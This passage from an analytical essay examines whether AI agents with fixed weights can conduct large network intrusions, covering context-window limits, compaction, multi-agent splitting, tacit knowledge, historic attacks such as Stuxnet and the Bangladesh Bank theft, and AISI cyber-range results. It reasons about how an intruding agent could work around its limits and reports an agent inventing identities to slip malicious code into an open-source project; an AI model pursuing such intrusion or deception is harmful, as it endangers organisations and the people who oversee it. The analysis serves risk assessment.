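| Material | Tokens | One-million-token windows | Reading time for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 machines, as in The Last Ones | 400,000 | 0.4 | 13 days |
| 2,000 machines | 40 million | 40 | 3.7 years |
| 8,000 machines, as at the university | 160 million | 160 | 15 years |
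| A million documents | 1 billion | 1,000 | 91 years |

On these assumptions, a complete description of The Last Ones would take up only part of a single context window. So would a description of the networks of 25 to 50 machines that most models failed to beat in 2025. Success on ranges of this size therefore shows very little about whether an agent can handle large volumes of information.

The limit is much tighter for anything other than text. Epoch AI estimates that a million tokens cover about half an hour of screen recording, at two images a second and 250 tokens an image, so ten million would cover about six hours. By contrast, it roughly estimates that everything an office worker reads and thinks in a year would take 35 million tokens as text, slightly less than the descriptions of the 2,000 machines.

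### How much of the window a model can use

The leading models all have context windows of about a million tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists one million for Anthropic's best public model. *GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI* (2026) lists 1,050,000 for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, with input limited to 922,000. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also has about a million, but longer thinking leaves less room for input because, according to 杨 (2026) in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个* ("Google's Gemini 4 Argon launches with an output limit of a million tokens"), the model's input, thinking and output all share that space.

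Larger windows could solve the problem, but the largest ones appear to have grown far more slowly than the 30 times a year that Epoch AI estimated in 2025. At that rate, a one-million-token window would grow large enough for the 2,000 machines in 13 months and for the million documents in about two years. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at a million tokens in February 2024 and no window larger than two million for early 2026. Cost is part of the reason. Epoch AI reports that Google DeepMind chose not to release a ten-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro because of the expense of running it. Existing windows are also expensive to fill, and *GPT-6 Astra Review* reports that using GPT-6 Astra's window costs double beyond about the first quarter.

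Models also become less accurate well before their windows are full. *CorpusQA* (2026) tests models on questions that require analysing a whole collection of documents, which is close to what an intruder must do to get an overview of a network. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80 on collections of 128,000 tokens but 51 on collections of a million. That was by far the best score at the larger size, and another model fell to 12.

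An agent that reads too much may also make things up. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of documents. The median loss of accuracy at the longer length was 10.4 percentage points. For most models, much of the loss came from inventing more answers about things that were not in the documents. GLM 4.5 Air's share of invented answers, for example, rose from 3% to 12%. An intruder's agent with this fault might describe the purpose of a server that does not exist.

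Models do worse on longer inputs only partly because they fail to find the right passage. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that small models solved fewer problems as the text grew longer, even when they could still retrieve the evidence and the added text was blank space. Filling a context window with irrelevant files may therefore hurt an agent's performance even if the agent can ignore them.

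*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test to an intruder's situation. The test gave models 50 clear instructions from a practice attack on a Windows network, after filling part of the context window with realistic clutter such as scan results and session histories. Accuracy stayed above 90% until the window was 40% full, then fell to 78% at 60% full and 61% at 80%. When the window was more than 40% full, 42% of failures involved the model ignoring relevant information from earlier in the window, and 31% involved it making up tool results.

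All these tests used models that are now well out of date, and the last one used models from 2024. Current models very likely do better. But if the 40% threshold still applied, only 400,000 tokens of a million-token window would be useful, and the 2,000 machines would need 100 windows instead of 40.

### Searching, filtering and querying

The usual way around the limit is to search first and read only what the search returns. Scattered Spider uses a victim's internal document sites this way. It works well for a specific question, such as how staff log in from home, because a few documents contain the answer and probably use predictable words.

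Search results still have to fit in the context window. A search that discards 99.9% of a million documents leaves 1,000, or a million tokens, which fills the window. The agent has to rule out almost every document unread, based on the search terms it thought of. If staff call the backup server "the vault", an agent that searches for "backup" may never find the page about it.

Searching works worst when the information is a pattern across many documents rather than a passage in one. Suppose a company's help desk habitually resets passwords for one contractor's staff without the usual checks. Nobody has written this down, but a few dozen support tickets spread over two years show the desk closing such requests in under a minute. A search for password resets would return thousands of tickets, and none of those few dozen would look odd by itself. The agent would find the pattern only if it already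 suspected the habit or compared all the tickets.

A database query can make that comparison if the ticket system stores the requester's company and the closing time in separate fields. The query can return a short list of the average time for each company, however many tickets there are. An agent can query directories and cloud inventories about accounts and machines in the same way. The 40 million tokens are therefore a much smaller obstacle to learning a network's layout and permissions than they seem. The agent still misses anything the database has no field for, including the reason for an exception.

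An agent can also write a program to go through the files, since a program has no context window. Machine descriptions are repetitive because companies set up most of their computers alike. If 95% of each description were identical across all 2,000 machines, a program could reduce 40 million tokens to about two million by storing the shared part once and only the differences for each machine. Documents are harder to process this way because prose has no fixed format. The intruder in the Mexican water utility case dealt with that problem by having GPT models turn stolen data into structured text, which is easier to sort and search. However, a search of that text would miss any detail the models left out.

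To write a query or a program, someone has to know what to ask for. But an agent can ask broad questions, such as which machines differ most from the rest, and these often turn up things it had not thought of. Broad questions are therefore better than a keyword search for exploring an unfamiliar network.

### What compaction loses

Each time the scaffold compacts a full window, the summary may leave out something the agent will need. Suppose that a fact has a 95% chance of surviving each summary. After n summaries, the probability that it is still there is

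0.95ⁿ

which is 0.36 for 20 summaries. An agent that read the descriptions of all 2,000 machines in order, with a summary each time the window filled, would need about 39 summaries. Facts about the first machines would survive with a probability of 0.14, and the average for the whole network would be about 0.44.

Saving facts to a file makes them much more likely to survive. If the agent has a 90% chance of writing a fact in notes that it never shortens, and its summaries keep 36% of the facts missing from those notes, a fact survives with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.36, or about 0.94.

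This is optimistic, because it treats the two kinds of loss as independent. An agent that doesn't see why a fact matters will probably leave it out of both the summary and the notes. For the same reason, facts won't all have the same chance of surviving. If half of them were certain to survive every summary and the other half had a 90% chance each time, 56% would be left after 20 summaries, but nearly all the lost facts would be ones that had not seemed important. Such a fact might be the name of an old test server that becomes useful only when the agent finds a login for it hours later.

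A record that has dropped out of the context window is usually still on the network, unlike a forgotten experience. An agent that has noted a file's location can reopen it when it needs the details, so the best notes may work more like an index than a summary. Rereading takes time and gives defenders another chance to notice the intruder, but it lets the agent recover the record as long as it remembers that the record exists.

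Deng and colleagues examined 200 failed runs by five systems for penetration testing (authorised break-ins) and attributed 18% of the failures to lost context. Typically, the agent had found a login during reconnaissance but lost it before using it, and either had to find it again or failed to get in. In another case, an agent made 47 attempts to crack a stored password, and by then its context had deteriorated so much that it never went back to a clue it had already collected.

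The largest network in that study had only five machines. At 20,000 tokens each, their descriptions would take up a tenth of a million-token window, so most of the crowding probably came from the agents' own long tool outputs and records of failed attempts. Some runs used GPT-4o, whose window is only 128,000 tokens. An agent can therefore fill its context window even on a network small enough to read in full, and a large network makes this worse.

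Deng and colleagues then built an agent that stores machines, services and logins in a database outside the context window and loads only the entries relevant to its current target. It also compresses less relevant material as the window approaches 40% full. In tests with GPT-5.2, the agent took over four of five machines with this memory and three without it. On a set of 104 web puzzles, the memory raised the success rate from 77% to 85%. One additional machine is weak evidence. The puzzles usually take no more than three steps, so the improvement there may come more from keeping the window uncluttered than from preserving facts the agent would otherwise have lost.

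The same paper gives a reason to expect the problem to shrink. The five existing systems differed less from one another with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, and Deng and colleagues argue that features such as automatic summaries mostly made up for the short windows of older models. But they also say that better models won't remove the need to keep records outside the window. OpenAI has since worked on compaction, and SiliconANGLE reports that the company partly credits a new way of managing this data for GPT-6 Astra's performance on complex tasks.

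### Reading the token counts

Long test runs don't prove that agents have overcome the limit. Zorz reports that the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 73 times what a one-million-token window holds. The agent may have read less than 73 windows' worth of material, because a token total may count the agent's history again each time the model rereads it.

Repeated text can make up most of a token total. Ward (2026), in *Your prompt is 3% of the tokens*, measured a single run of a coding agent planning software work. Of roughly 9.9 million tokens, 8.7 million were text the model reread from a cache, a store that lets it process repeated text with less computation. If the Zero Energy total had the same mix, only about nine million of its tokens would be new.

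The new material could also be far less than that. An agent with an average of 200,000 tokens in its window would reach 73 million tokens after about 365 actions, possibly after reading less than a million tokens of new text. Zero Energy is a small, tidy network. The result is strong evidence that a model can keep an investigation going for 15 hours, but it may be irrelevant to networks whose records exceed the window.

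AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* provides better evidence on working past the context limit. AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at a hacking task, and used compaction, which summarizes earlier work, to keep the history within a fixed window. About 8% of the tasks were solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models had usually stopped improving much sooner, partly because they lost track of what they had done. Newer models, from November 2025 on, kept making progress, so whatever the summaries left out often did not stop them.

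The improvement is slow, however. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If going from 10 to 20 million tokens adds five points, the next five take another 20 million, and the five after that take 40 million. A longer run can make up for poor choices about what to read only if the intruder has plenty of time.

### Dividing the network among agents

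An intruder can also give each part of the network to a different agent. If every agent read no more than 400,000 tokens, 100 agents could cover the 2,000 machines. Each agent could then write a 4,000-token report, and a supervising agent could read all 100 reports within the same 400,000-token limit.

The cost would not stop a serious attacker. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, according to Artificial Analysis, so reading the machine descriptions once would cost $320 and reading the million documents $8,000, not counting what the agents write. The volume of a large network therefore does not prevent AI agents from reading all of it, but combining what they have read is difficult.

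In this arrangement the supervisor gets about 150 words on each machine. For the million documents, the same method would take 2,500 agents, and each report would have room for only seven or eight words per document. The reports would total ten million tokens, so the intruder would also need a layer of agents to summarise them.

Connections between distant facts are the most likely to be missed. If an attack depends on combining facts about two machines, and the intruder has assigned machines to the 100 agents at random, the same agent will see both facts only about one time in 100. Otherwise, the agents have to include both facts in their reports, although neither may look important alone. Assigning machines by department or function would help, because related machines would usually go to the same agent, but it wouldn't catch the unexpected connections that an intruder may value most, such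 as a forgotten account that works in two departments.

Agents also need to know what the others have done. *From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave and colleagues, 2025) studied older penetration-testing systems, some of which split planning and acting between separate modules. Modules that did not share memory properly often repeated commands that had already worked or restarted tasks without knowing how the last attempt had ended. Adding shared memory and messages between modules was among the changes that improved results. But everything the agents share takes up space in their context windows, which limits how much each can know about the others' work.

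### How much an intruder has to read

People break into large networks without reading most of what is there, and those who extort money evidently manage with a very small sample of the records. In Mandiant's cases where the intruders revealed themselves, most of them extortionists, the median stay was seven days. At 30,000 tokens a day, one person would read 210,000 tokens in that time, about a fifth of a million-token window. A team of five would read about one full window.

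A frozen-weight model can hold more text at once than a human intruder reads in a week, so volume by itself gives people no advantage. The choice of which records to read matters more. Among the agent failures that Deng and colleagues studied, 16% came from committing to one route before looking around properly, and 12% from a poor balance between gathering information and acting on it, typically too much gathering. The researchers think that experienced human testers avoid both mistakes by sensing how hard a route will be. Giving their agent an explicit estimate of difficulty reduced the share of failures due to poor planning or lost context from 58% to 27%, which suggests that a scaffold can supply some of that sense.

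A large volume of data protects an organisation best when the intruder needs an overview of it, for example to decide which of a million documents would be most damaging to lose. No search term will find "the most valuable file", and an agent that relied on short summaries might discard that file. Human intruders have the same trouble, as the smash-and-grab attacks showed.

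## Knowledge that was never written down

An agent that could read every file on a network would still miss what the staff know but have never recorded. Longer context windows and better searches wouldn't help. If intruders often need such knowledge, premise 2, that most target knowledge sits in readable records, is weaker than the number of records suggests. If they need it for the most harmful intrusions, premise 4, that an intruder can do serious harm without the knowledge missing from those records, is also doubtful.

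### Polanyi and Collins

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was a familiar face, which people can pick out of a crowd without being able to say how. He also noted that police had begun to show witnesses pictures of noses, mouths and other features, and that a witness who could not describe a face could use them to put together a reasonable likeness. So with the right method, an outsider can sometimes obtain knowledge that its owner cannot put into words.

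In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. One of them, relational tacit knowledge, is what people could write down but have not, perhaps because they are keeping it secret, assume that everyone knows it, or don't realise that it matters. In the early 1970s, Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. Nobody managed it from published articles alone, and those who succeeded had all been in touch with people who already had a working one. For example, one electrical lead had to be short, and a builder who copied a working laser closely could get this right without knowing that it mattered.

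On a network, the equivalent might be an old server that nobody restarts. Two people remember that the payroll program was down for three days after the last restart. They would tell a new colleague who asked, but this isn't in the manual.

Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill. A cyclist keeps balance without being able to explain how, and a plant operator may hear that a pump is about to fail or have a feel for how fast to open a valve. Collins does not think it is out of reach for machines in principle. Polanyi worked out a rule for balancing a bicycle that relates the curve of the path to the rider's lean and speed. People cannot apply the rule fast enough while riding, but a computer could.

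Collective tacit knowledge comes only from taking part in a community. Collins's example is cycling in traffic, which depends on conventions that differ between countries and change over time. In a finance department, the written rule may require two managers to approve any large payment, while in practice one of them signs whatever the chief accountant has agreed to. The staff also share a sense of which requests are odd enough to justify a phone call. Collins saw no way to build a machine that could acquire such knowledge. Language models have since learned many social conventions from text, but the habits of one finance department are not in their training data.

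### Watching bank staff

Criminals who rob banks electronically have had to learn how bank staff work. *Carbanak APT* (2015), a report by the security company Kaspersky, describes a gang that attacked up to 100 financial institutions and stole as much as $1 billion. The gang recorded the screens of employees who handled money transfers, then imitated their routines so that its own transfers looked normal. Each theft took two to four months, from infecting the first computer to taking the money. Kaspersky noted that a bank's choice of software made no difference, presumably because the gang learned how to use it from the recordings.

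The gang evidently found the banks' written procedures insufficient, or found it easier to watch the clerks than to look for the procedures. This counts against premise 2. But most of what the gang learned was relational, since any of the clerks could have written out the steps, and the gang learned it from recordings without ever working at a bank. A model can also study recordings, or it can get much of the same information in far fewer tokens from a log of the clerks' keystrokes and past transfers.

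The thieves who attacked Bangladesh Bank, Bangladesh's central bank, also had to know how the staff checked payments. In February 2016 they used the bank's connection to SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment orders, to request $951 million from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The bank printed its SWIFT messages, and the thieves' malware tampered with both the payment records and the printouts, according to BAE Systems, a defence company that analysed it. Staff found the printer out of order the next day and took it for an ordinary fault. BAE Systems linked the same group to an attempt on a Vietnamese bank, where the malware altered PDF statements instead. The group had apparently found out how each bank checked its payments.

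According to the American criminal complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, the intruders gained access to Bangladesh Bank's network in about March 2015, nearly a year before the theft. They did not necessarily spend that year learning the network. The complaint dates their move onto the SWIFT system to 29 January 2016, only six days before they sent the payment orders.

The thieves still made mistakes. Reuters reported that the New York Fed at first rejected all 35 orders because they lacked the names of intermediary banks. The thieves corrected and resent the orders, and five, worth $101 million, went through. Banks along the way stopped one of the five, for $20 million, after noticing a misspelled payee. The Fed held back the other 30 largely by luck, because an address on them included the word "Jupiter", which was also the name of a shipping company under sanctions.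 Another year inside Bangladesh Bank would not have taught the thieves to avoid that word. They left out the bank names because of a gap in their knowledge of the payment system, which they filled within hours by correcting the rejected orders, as an agent with fixed weights could also have done.

### What leaves a trace

People who never documented the old server have probably mentioned it elsewhere. There may be a help-desk ticket from the three days without payroll, a chat message asking a new administrator to leave the machine alone, and a listing showing it has run for six years. An agent that found any two of these would have good reason to be careful with the server. Payment records can also show who approves payments in practice, how long approval takes and which requests led to questions. Like Polanyi's police, the agent would be piecing together knowledge that nobody had described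 to it.

Some unwritten knowledge leaves far fewer traces. Colleagues who sit in the same room may settle everything by talking, and people don't mention a fact, such as the length of the laser's lead, if nobody has noticed that it matters. Traces such as login records also tend to leave out the reasons for people's actions, so an agent that saw a manager approve every payment within a minute might wrongly expect a forged request to pass just as quickly.

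How much this matters depends on the intruder's goal. Employees need to know about the old server to avoid causing an outage, but an extortionist may want to cause one. A spy who plans to stay for years has the same reasons as employees to be careful, and also needs to go unnoticed. Unwritten knowledge therefore protects an organisation better against quiet intruders than against destructive ones, at least on an office network.

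Researchers could measure how much tacit knowledge leaves a trace by interviewing an organisation's staff for facts that a newcomer would need and that appear in no manual, then counting how many an agent could recover from the organisation's email, chat and tickets. Without such a measurement, the claim that Collins's relational tacit knowledge "often" leaves traces rests on cases such as the Lapsus$ and Scattered Spider intrusions, in which people searched these sources and found what they needed.

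### Power grids and centrifuges

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. In *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), Lee, Assante and Conway concluded that the intruders had been inside for at least six months. The companies used three different control systems, and the intruders learned to operate each one through the operators' own screens. Lee and colleagues considered this long reconnaissance the group's greatest strength, ahead of its tools and technical expertise.

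The case is good evidence that disrupting a grid takes more preparation than stealing files from a server, but it is less clear that the intruders needed much tacit knowledge. Engineers design control screens to show operators what each switch does, and turning the power off requires far less understanding than keeping the grid stable. The operators' skill mattered more afterwards, when crews went to the substations and restored the power by hand within about six hours.

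A second attack, a year later, blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Joe Slowik of Dragos argued in 2019 that the intruders also wanted to disable the equipment that protects the lines, so that operators rushing to restore power would cause physical damage. Such a plan depends on predicting how a particular group of people will behave under pressure, which requires something close to Collins's collective tacit knowledge. Programming mistakes made the plan fail before the operators' reaction could matter, so nobody knows whether the intruders had predicted it correctly.

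Stuxnet required the most preparation. This software, discovered in 2010, sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and journalists attribute it to the United States and Israel. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. David Sanger of The New York Times reported that an early program sent back a map of the plant's control computers, and that the developers tested later versions on centrifuges of the same type until the machines broke. Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported in 2019 that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had supplied information from inside the plant and helped get the software in.

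The tests produced knowledge that the plant's own staff probably did not have. An engineer with ten years at Natanz would have known how to keep centrifuges running, but would have had little reason to learn how to wreck them unnoticed. Neither that experience nor training a model on the plant's records could have replaced the tests. An AI agent planning similar sabotage would be held back by the lack of a replica to experiment on, as a human team would be. This limit has nothing to do with the agent's fixed weights.

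Less sophisticated attackers also face this difficulty. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) discusses about 40 incidents that Kaspersky collected from the second quarter of 2026, and argues that the few attackers who destroyed machinery, unlike the rest, understood it. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder changed valve settings so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded and ruined a refrigeration system's compressors. Engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system. Help Net Security points out that sending a command to a controller is easy, and that the hard part is knowing which command will break the machine.

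However, much of that knowledge is general and appears in refrigeration textbooks, so a model may well have it in its weights before it enters any plant. Help Net Security sees the same danger in Claude's discovery of the gateway at the Mexican water utility, but recognising a gateway takes far less expertise than knowing how to damage the plant behind it.

The article's contrasting example is also weaker than it looks. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, never affected a plant because an ordinary bug in its targeting check made it delete itself. A good coding model might have caught that bug. The malware's developers had also left the code meant to act on the equipment unfinished, which may reflect ignorance of water treatment.

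### Lindsay, Slayton and Smeets

Scholars of international security have used Stuxnet to argue that cyber sabotage is much harder than it sounds. Jon Lindsay, in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), concluded that the intelligence, planning and testing that Stuxnet required favour strong states over weak ones. Attackers also tend to hold back for fear that a complicated operation will fail or expose them.

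In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton argued that the cost of an operation depends mainly on how skilfully an organisation creates and manages complex technology, so nobody can say in general whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. She estimated that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. She attributed the success of most other attacks to poor management by defenders and to the attackers' simpler goals. This fits premise 4 well, since an intruder with a simple goal doesn't need most of what Stuxnet's developers had to learn.

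Max Smeets's *No Shortcuts* (2022) asks why so few states have built effective military hacking units. He lists five things a unit needs: people, exploits (ways of using software flaws), tools, infrastructure and an organisation that makes them work together. He considers people the most important, including analysts, linguists, testers and administrators as well as hackers. Much of what they know is tacit, so a state that buys or steals another's tools does not acquire the skill to use them well.

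All three wrote before agents could carry out long attacks, and AI affects their arguments differently. Smeets's argument about tools is the most vulnerable. A stolen tool cannot adapt itself to a new network, but an agent can rewrite its tools as it goes. Anyone with access to the model also gets the same general skill, so attackers can now rent some of the expertise that a state once had to build over years. Lindsay's points about intelligence and testing hold up better, because a model's weights contain neither the layout of a secret plant nor the results of experiments that nobody has done. Slayton's argument applies to both sides, since defenders can use the same models to manage their networks.

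Their conclusions also depend heavily on Stuxnet, which was unusually demanding because its developers wanted precise damage that would go unnoticed for a long time. Simply stopping a factory is easier. According to Help Net Security, a group that American agencies believe is linked to Iran has interfered with controllers at water, energy and government sites since at least March 2026, using the manufacturers' own configuration software to connect to devices exposed to the internet. In some cases it changed the numbers on operators' screens. Changing them could be dangerous, but it takes far less knowledge than Stuxnet did.

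### Cooling Tower and other industrial tests

AISI's range Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In a March 2026 paper, AISI reported that the most recent models completed fewer than one and a half steps on average. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones but not Cooling Tower. Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems, so its failure is poor evidence about how well it understood industrial equipment. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed in the same part.

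AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. This appears to be the latest published result for the range. AISI has since built harder ranges, but its December results are for the Zero Energy office network.

With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even a 30% rate would be enough for an attacker who could keep trying, since the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts would be

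1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

On the range, a failed attempt has no consequences. There are no defenders, the agent starts with access to the network, and it is not penalized for setting off alarms. At a real plant, the first failure might bring an engineer to the control room, and it might also cause damage. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, notes that industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected traffic, so even an unsuccessful attack could disrupt essential services.

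Other tests suggest that industrial systems in themselves pose few problems for the best models. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the consulting company Booz Allen tested AI models on unfamiliar industrial systems in an isolated laboratory. (OT, or operational technology, means the computers that run physical equipment.) The models met every objective in eight scenarios, adapted when something blocked them, and moved real machinery within minutes. In one case, they got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes.

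The security company Frenos tested planning alone. In 2,520 attempts, it gave ten models information about possible targets and asked them to work out the steps to a specific objective. Sabin reports that three models produced a successful plan about 90% of the time, while three others that Frenos also counted among the most advanced succeeded 18% to 32% of the time. The best open-weight model from outside the United States reached 36%, and the best American one reached 5%. Frenos did not name the models. Its co-founder Harry Thomas said that a more capable scaffold might have helped them do better.

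Models with comparable information performed differently, which suggests that general skill matters, as it did on the office ranges. But Frenos supplied the facts about each target in writing, so its test doesn't cover facts that nobody wrote down. Booz Allen's test is more relevant because its models had to explore the target themselves. Still, moving a piece of equipment falls far short of predicting how a 40-year-old plant full of repairs and workarounds will respond, or what its operators will do next. Both companies sell security services to organisations that would find these results alarming.

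An agent could learn some of a plant's behaviour from the plant's own measurements. Many plants store years of sensor readings, which show how pressure or temperature changed each time an operator adjusted something. An operator's bodily skill therefore leaves a record of its effects, even if the operator could not explain it. But the record mostly covers normal operation, and sabotage requires knowing how the plant behaves outside it.

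### Passing for an insider

Collins has also studied how well an outsider can pass for a member of a community. He spent years doing research among gravitational-wave physicists but never did the physics himself. He and one of the physicists then each answered seven questions about the field, and nine other specialists tried to tell which answers were the physicist's. Nature reported in 2006 that seven of the specialists could not decide and two thought Collins was the physicist. Collins uses the term "interactional expertise" for fluency in a community's language without the ability to do its work.

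Collins acquired that fluency through long conversation, which supports his view that people learn such things by taking part. But the test consisted of written answers, and language models are good at writing convincingly in a specialist's style. An agent with a year of a finance department's email would have plenty of examples of how its members ask each other for things. It would lack their in-person conversations, which might matter a great deal if the recipient of its message had been there.

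A fraud may need little unwritten knowledge. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering company Arup made 15 transfers worth about $25 million after a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Everyone else on the call was fake, apparently made from public recordings. The employee had suspected the first email, but the thieves overcame that suspicion by imitating people whom the employee trusted to judge what was normal at the company.

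There is little evidence on agents that try this unaided. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes an AISI test in which an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented several identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but a person rejected it. This one failure is weak evidence about how convincing the identities were, since the maintainer may simply have disliked the code.

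Sustaining an imitation for months would be harder than fooling someone once, because the impostor would have to keep up with absences, private jokes and quarrels that colleagues mostly discuss aloud. The finance department can also protect itself without relying on anyone's sense of what is normal, by confirming every unusual payment with a call to a number it already has. Even a perfect imitation in an email will then fail, unless the intruder also controls the phone.

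## Judgment that comes from repeated exposure

An experienced intruder may glance at a list of 200 servers and pick the right one without being able to say why. Reading the network does not answer this part of Patel's objection well, because these hunches come from many earlier attempts and their results. An agent with fixed weights also makes attempts and sees results, but it loses what it learns once its context window and notes are gone.

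### When to trust a hunch

The psychologists Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), tried to settle when professionals' intuitions deserve trust. They expected to disagree, because Klein had spent years studying fire commanders with excellent instincts, while Kahneman had mostly studied people whose instincts were wrong. They agreed on two conditions: the environment must be regular enough that certain cues reliably go with certain outcomes, and the person must have long practice in it with quick, clear feedback.

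Nurses in a newborn ward met both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but couldn't at first explain how. Interviewers asked them about particular cases and compiled a list of the cues they had used, a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, and a training programme then taught the cues to newcomers. The nurses' judgment came from years of exposure, but others could learn at least part of it from a description.

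People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue with unwashed hands, which infected the patient. He was presumably very sure of his hunches, but Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to whether a hunch is right.

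Much of an intruder's work meets the two conditions, because companies build their networks from the same few products and a login works or fails within seconds. Feedback on avoiding detection is less reliable, because defenders who have noticed an intruder may watch for days before they act. If a security team usually takes a week to respond, six quiet days are almost no evidence that a risky action went unnoticed. An intruder who has been careless ten times without consequences may be gaining false confidence, as the physician did. Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest that even veterans will be worse at judging what defenders have seen than at judging where to find a password, though Kahneman and Klein didn't study intruders.

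### What professional testers say

Security testers talk about hunches. Happe and Cito (2023), in *Understanding Hackers' Work*, interviewed 12 professional testers with an average of nine years' experience. One described an organ that tingles when something looks fishy. Asked where their intuition came from, the testers mentioned earlier tests, hacking competitions, previous work for the same client or industry, and years of writing software and making the same mistakes themselves.

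Testers gain local judgment only from previous work for the same client, and it seems to help. One tester said of repeat customers that "you already know how they tick". Happe and Cito also report that red teams, which imitate real attackers for a month or more, have trouble adding people partway through because newcomers don't know the target as the others do. This supports the objection, although the interviews don't show how far good notes would make up for missing experience.

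Still, these professionals usually have little time to develop a feel for one company. A typical internal network test takes seven to ten days. The testers overwhelmingly recommended that clients give them more information at the start, such as documentation, logins or source code, because it saves time and lets them cover more. They treat reading as a substitute for some of the exposure they would otherwise need, as an agent can, according to the reply.

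In a 2018 study, researchers at the University of Maryland interviewed 25 software testers and independent hackers about how they find flaws. The two groups worked in much the same way but got different results, largely because their experience had taught them different things about security. This fits the idea that much of the judgment involved is general skill, which people build up on many targets and apply to new ones.

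Interviews are weak evidence about intuition, because skilled people often don't know which cues guide them. Happe and Cito add that testers may find flaws where they usually look and never learn about the ones they missed. Their sample was also small and mostly Central European, and it included only law-abiding people.

### Judgment about networks in general

The objection does not distinguish judgment about networks in general from judgment about one network. A developer can train general judgment into a model before anyone uses it. Chess masters are thought to recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about a decade of serious play to acquire. A model can get the equivalent experience in training, and it keeps what it learned when the developer freezes the weights.

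The simplest method is to train a model on written accounts of practice break-ins. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), training on 1,000 such accounts more than doubled the share of benchmark tasks that one mid-sized model completed, to 72.72%. However, the accounts include only what their writers thought to record, which may not include their hunches.

Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by letting the model make its own attempts and reinforcing the choices that led to success. *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) describes Pentest-R1, a system that learned basic attack logic from more than 500 recorded exercises and then practised on interactive hacking puzzles. The practice taught it to correct its own errors and reduced blind guessing. It provided the repetition with quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein require, but before the intrusion. *To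 Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proposes that defenders train such agents in closed, audited ranges, partly because attackers can train their own from models with public weights.

An agent that practises on too few networks learns habits that fail on others. *NASimJax* (2026) presents a simulator fast enough for an agent to practise for a billion steps on networks of up to 40 machines. Agents that practised on sparse layouts coped better with unfamiliar networks, including networks denser than those they had trained on.

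The most relevant experiment let some agents keep updating their weights after they reached the target network. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026) simulated a company network of 11 machines in six versions that differed only in the machines' addresses. They trained agents on five versions and tested them on the sixth. Conventional agents that had learned to depend on particular addresses did much worse on the new version. Two other agents could update their weights on the new network using 150 practice attacks, but they recovered only partly.

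Agents built on a language model from OpenAI did best. The model's weights stayed fixed, and in the simplest design it had no training on any version of the network. It received a description of what it had found so far and a list of its last ten actions with their results. It sometimes got stuck repeating itself or trying impossible actions.

The language model, whose weights were fixed, did better than the agents whose weights changed on the target, but the comparison was uneven. The language model had more than 100 billion parameters and had learned a great deal about computers in training, while the other agents were tiny networks with no knowledge beyond what they learned on the target. The experiment therefore shows that learning on the target does little for an agent that lacks general skill, but not whether the language model would have done even better if its own weights had changed.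 A real intruder also couldn't rehearse 150 attacks on a victim's network before starting.

*Staying on the Attack Path* argues that an agent on a large company network can't rely on its weights alone, because it has to connect small facts it found at very different times. Even an agent with good trained judgment therefore needs a written record of the target.

### Judgment about one network

Training before release cannot give an agent local judgment about a company that its developer has never seen. A human intruder also lacks that judgment on arrival, so the relevant comparison is with a human who has just broken in. The objection tends to compare the agent with a long-time employee instead.

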